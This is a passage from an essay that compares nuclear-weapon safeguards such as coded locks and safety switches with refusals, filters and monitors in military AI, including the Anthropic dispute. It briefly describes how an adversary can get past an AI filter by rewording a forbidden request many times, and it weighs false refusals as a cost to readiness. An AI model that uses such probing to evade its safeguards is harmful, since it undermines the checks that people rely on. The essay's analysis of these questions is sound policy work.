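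The crew could recover the lost time by overlapping the steps. If the 27 seconds include 5 seconds for aiming the launcher, the person could decide during those seconds and the shot would still be in time. Crews with the early PALs could similarly start their engines while they waited for the switches to open. Schlosser writes that this took between 30 seconds and two and a half minutes after someone entered the code. The longest delay was a sixth of a 15-minute alert, the same share as 5 seconds out of 30.

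The refusal rate also does not show whether errors cluster. If the 1 per cent of refusals occurred at random, a raid of 20 missiles would produce 0.2 refusals on average, and the crew would rarely face more than one. But if something in the description of the raid triggered them, the system would refuse all 20 requests in one raid out of 100. The average is the same, but in the second case the crew could lose the ship or the base. The services had the same concern about a hidden fault in a switch used in many weapons.

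Requiring a person's approval helps only if that person sometimes refuses. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes an American missile defence system that shot down a British aircraft during the Iraq war in 2003, killing both people aboard. The operators had one minute to override the system but trusted it. They had twelve times as long as the approval step in the example allows, so more time alone would not make a person an effective safeguard.

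### Rare orders and constant requests

Nuclear weapons would be used rarely and on a clear order, whereas an AI system may act thousands of times a day. Walske's limit is a one-in-a-million chance of nuclear detonation per accident, which would mean an average of one detonation in a million years if one weapon a year were in an accident. An AI safeguard that failed once in a million actions would fail about every ten days in a system that took 100,000 actions a day.

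Most of those failures would do far less harm than a nuclear explosion, and engineers could learn from them. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) distinguishes two approaches to safety on this basis. The military mostly tests conventional weapons to find and fix faults before fielding them, while nuclear power plants, where a single failure could be catastrophic, rely more on estimating risks in advance. Much military AI can follow the conventional approach, except where the consequences could be catastrophic. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) recommends banning AI from making nuclear launch decisions even under human oversight, partly because its behaviour can be unpredictable and its performance can drift over time.

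Adversaries can also probe an AI safeguard repeatedly. If each new wording of a forbidden request had an independent one-in-1,000 chance of getting through, 1,000 attempts would succeed about 63 per cent of the time:

1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.63.

A strong link can lock permanently after one wrong pattern because real operators know the exact signal. An AI service with a 1 per cent false refusal rate could not do the same, because a soldier who made 100 valid requests a day would have about a 63 per cent chance of being locked out on the first day (1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63).

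### Five candidate lessons

Designers should fit safeguards from the start. The B61-5 had modern electrical safety when it entered service in 1977, whereas the older Mark 28 did not begin to receive it until 1984. But a safeguard fitted early can still fail. The W47's safety mechanism was part of the original warhead, and it jammed. Software is easier to change later, because a developer can alter a filter without the kind of recall that thousands of bombs would need. The developer can remove a safeguard just as easily, though, and Hegseth's 30-day target for adopting new models leaves little time to check each version. Fitting safeguards early therefore matters most for hardware and network connections, which are harder to change.

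Safety and authorisation should have separate safeguards. Sandia kept its safety switches apart from its coded locks because the two should close at different times. The separation was never complete, because Peurifoy brought the unique signal to SAC's bombers by adding a generator to the control boxes for their coded locks. Sharing this equipment made the safety upgrade easier without making one switch do both jobs.

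An AI refusal can mix questions of safety and authority. The model may decline because a request is dangerous whoever makes it, or because it cannot tell whether the user has authority. If the military network has already verified that the user is a demolition instructor, the model does not have to guess about authority. It can still give the instructor a wrong answer, and verifying the user's identity does not solve that safety problem.

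Officials should measure how much a safeguard reduces readiness before they argue about it. The Joint Chiefs and SAC resisted coded locks, whose publicly known faults were in batteries and chargers outside the weapon, while the Navy accepted the W47's safety device, which jammed. Demands for measurement can also cause delay, as when Barker asked for accident probabilities that an earlier study had found nobody could calculate. AI safeguards differ because they can be tested in bulk. If a system answers 299 valid requests in a row, its operators can be 95 per cent confident that its false refusal rate is below 1 per cent, and they can repeat the test after each update without destroying any hardware. But the requests must resemble real ones, because DeepSeek R1 refused the veterans' questions far more often than questions about military rules.

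An independent group should have access to incident data. Peurifoy and Stevens did not see the military's secret accident list until decades later. Access alone would probably not have been enough. Sandia already had strong evidence in 1974, yet the last of the older weapons it worried about stayed on alert until 1990. A group reviewing military AI would also need a way to get a decision on its findings. Claude Gov's monitor records risk scores that Anthropic cannot see, so Anthropic may not learn about failures it could fix.

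Engineers should test the safeguard itself. More realistic tests could have exposed the W47's fault before production. It is less clear from the nuclear case that one bad safeguard discredits the rest, because the Joint Chiefs had already argued, according to Schlosser, that "no single device can be expected to increase both safety and readiness" before the W47's failure was known. The Anthropic case supports that lesson better. When the appeals court upheld a designation that also covered Claude Gov, it relied partly on Claude's refusals at another agency, which probably involved the commercial version.

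### The argument over the comparison

The nuclear locks are also a precedent for sharing safety technology with a rival. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) points out that the United States shared PAL technology with the Soviet Union to reduce the risk of accidental or rogue launches. Earlier contacts between the two countries' experts made the sharing easier, and the lack of such contacts hindered similar cooperation with China and Pakistan.

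Unlike a PAL, which did not make a bomb more powerful, AI safety techniques can make a system more capable. For example, developers use human ratings to train models to follow instructions, which makes the models both safer and more useful. This weakens the readiness objection to such training, though not to refusals. It also makes sharing the technique with a rival riskier, because the rival's models could become more capable too.

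RAND also uses a nuclear precedent to argue against sharing technical methods with China. American officials feared that better locks might lead Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness, which could increase the overall risk. Similarly, China might put a slightly safer but still unreliable AI system into military use. RAND therefore favours cooperation on subjects such as incident reporting, which all three of China's AI regulations required in some form when RAND wrote in January 2025. China's skilled researchers may discover most of the technical methods anyway, but RAND thinks even a few months' lead could matter.

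Another objection to the nuclear comparison is that AI spreads quickly. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* concludes that rules for AI must work "at software speed" because the barriers to entry are much lower than for nuclear technology. Even *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, which uses PALs and uranium controls as models, finds no nuclear parallel to the release of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A stolen bomb would still have its lock, and its thief could not copy it, but anyone with released weights can copy them and skip the expensive training, so a lock on the training run would not restrain them.

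The comparison with nuclear weapons can also support an argument for fewer limits on the military. In *Anthropic and Alignment*, an article about the Anthropic dispute in his Stratechery newsletter, Ben Thompson argued that if AI is as powerful as nuclear weapons, Anthropic is building a power base that could rival the US military (quoted in Gruber 2026). He thought the government would have a strong incentive to destroy a private company that held such power and tried to dictate terms. Wiblin, who defends Anthropic, calls Thompson's argument the most influential version of the charge that the company was naive to resist. Takshashila Institution's *The Non-Proliferation Trap* (2026) adds that AI companies had made the comparison themselves when they called for nuclear-style controls.

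Thompson's argument is about who should control a powerful technology, not whether a particular safeguard works. Nuclear history partly supports him, since Sandia never decided when the military could use a weapon. But Peurifoy could refuse to sign the release for a new design that lacked modern safety devices. Amodei's objection that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare resembles that technical judgement, but his limit on mass surveillance would apply even if the model worked perfectly.
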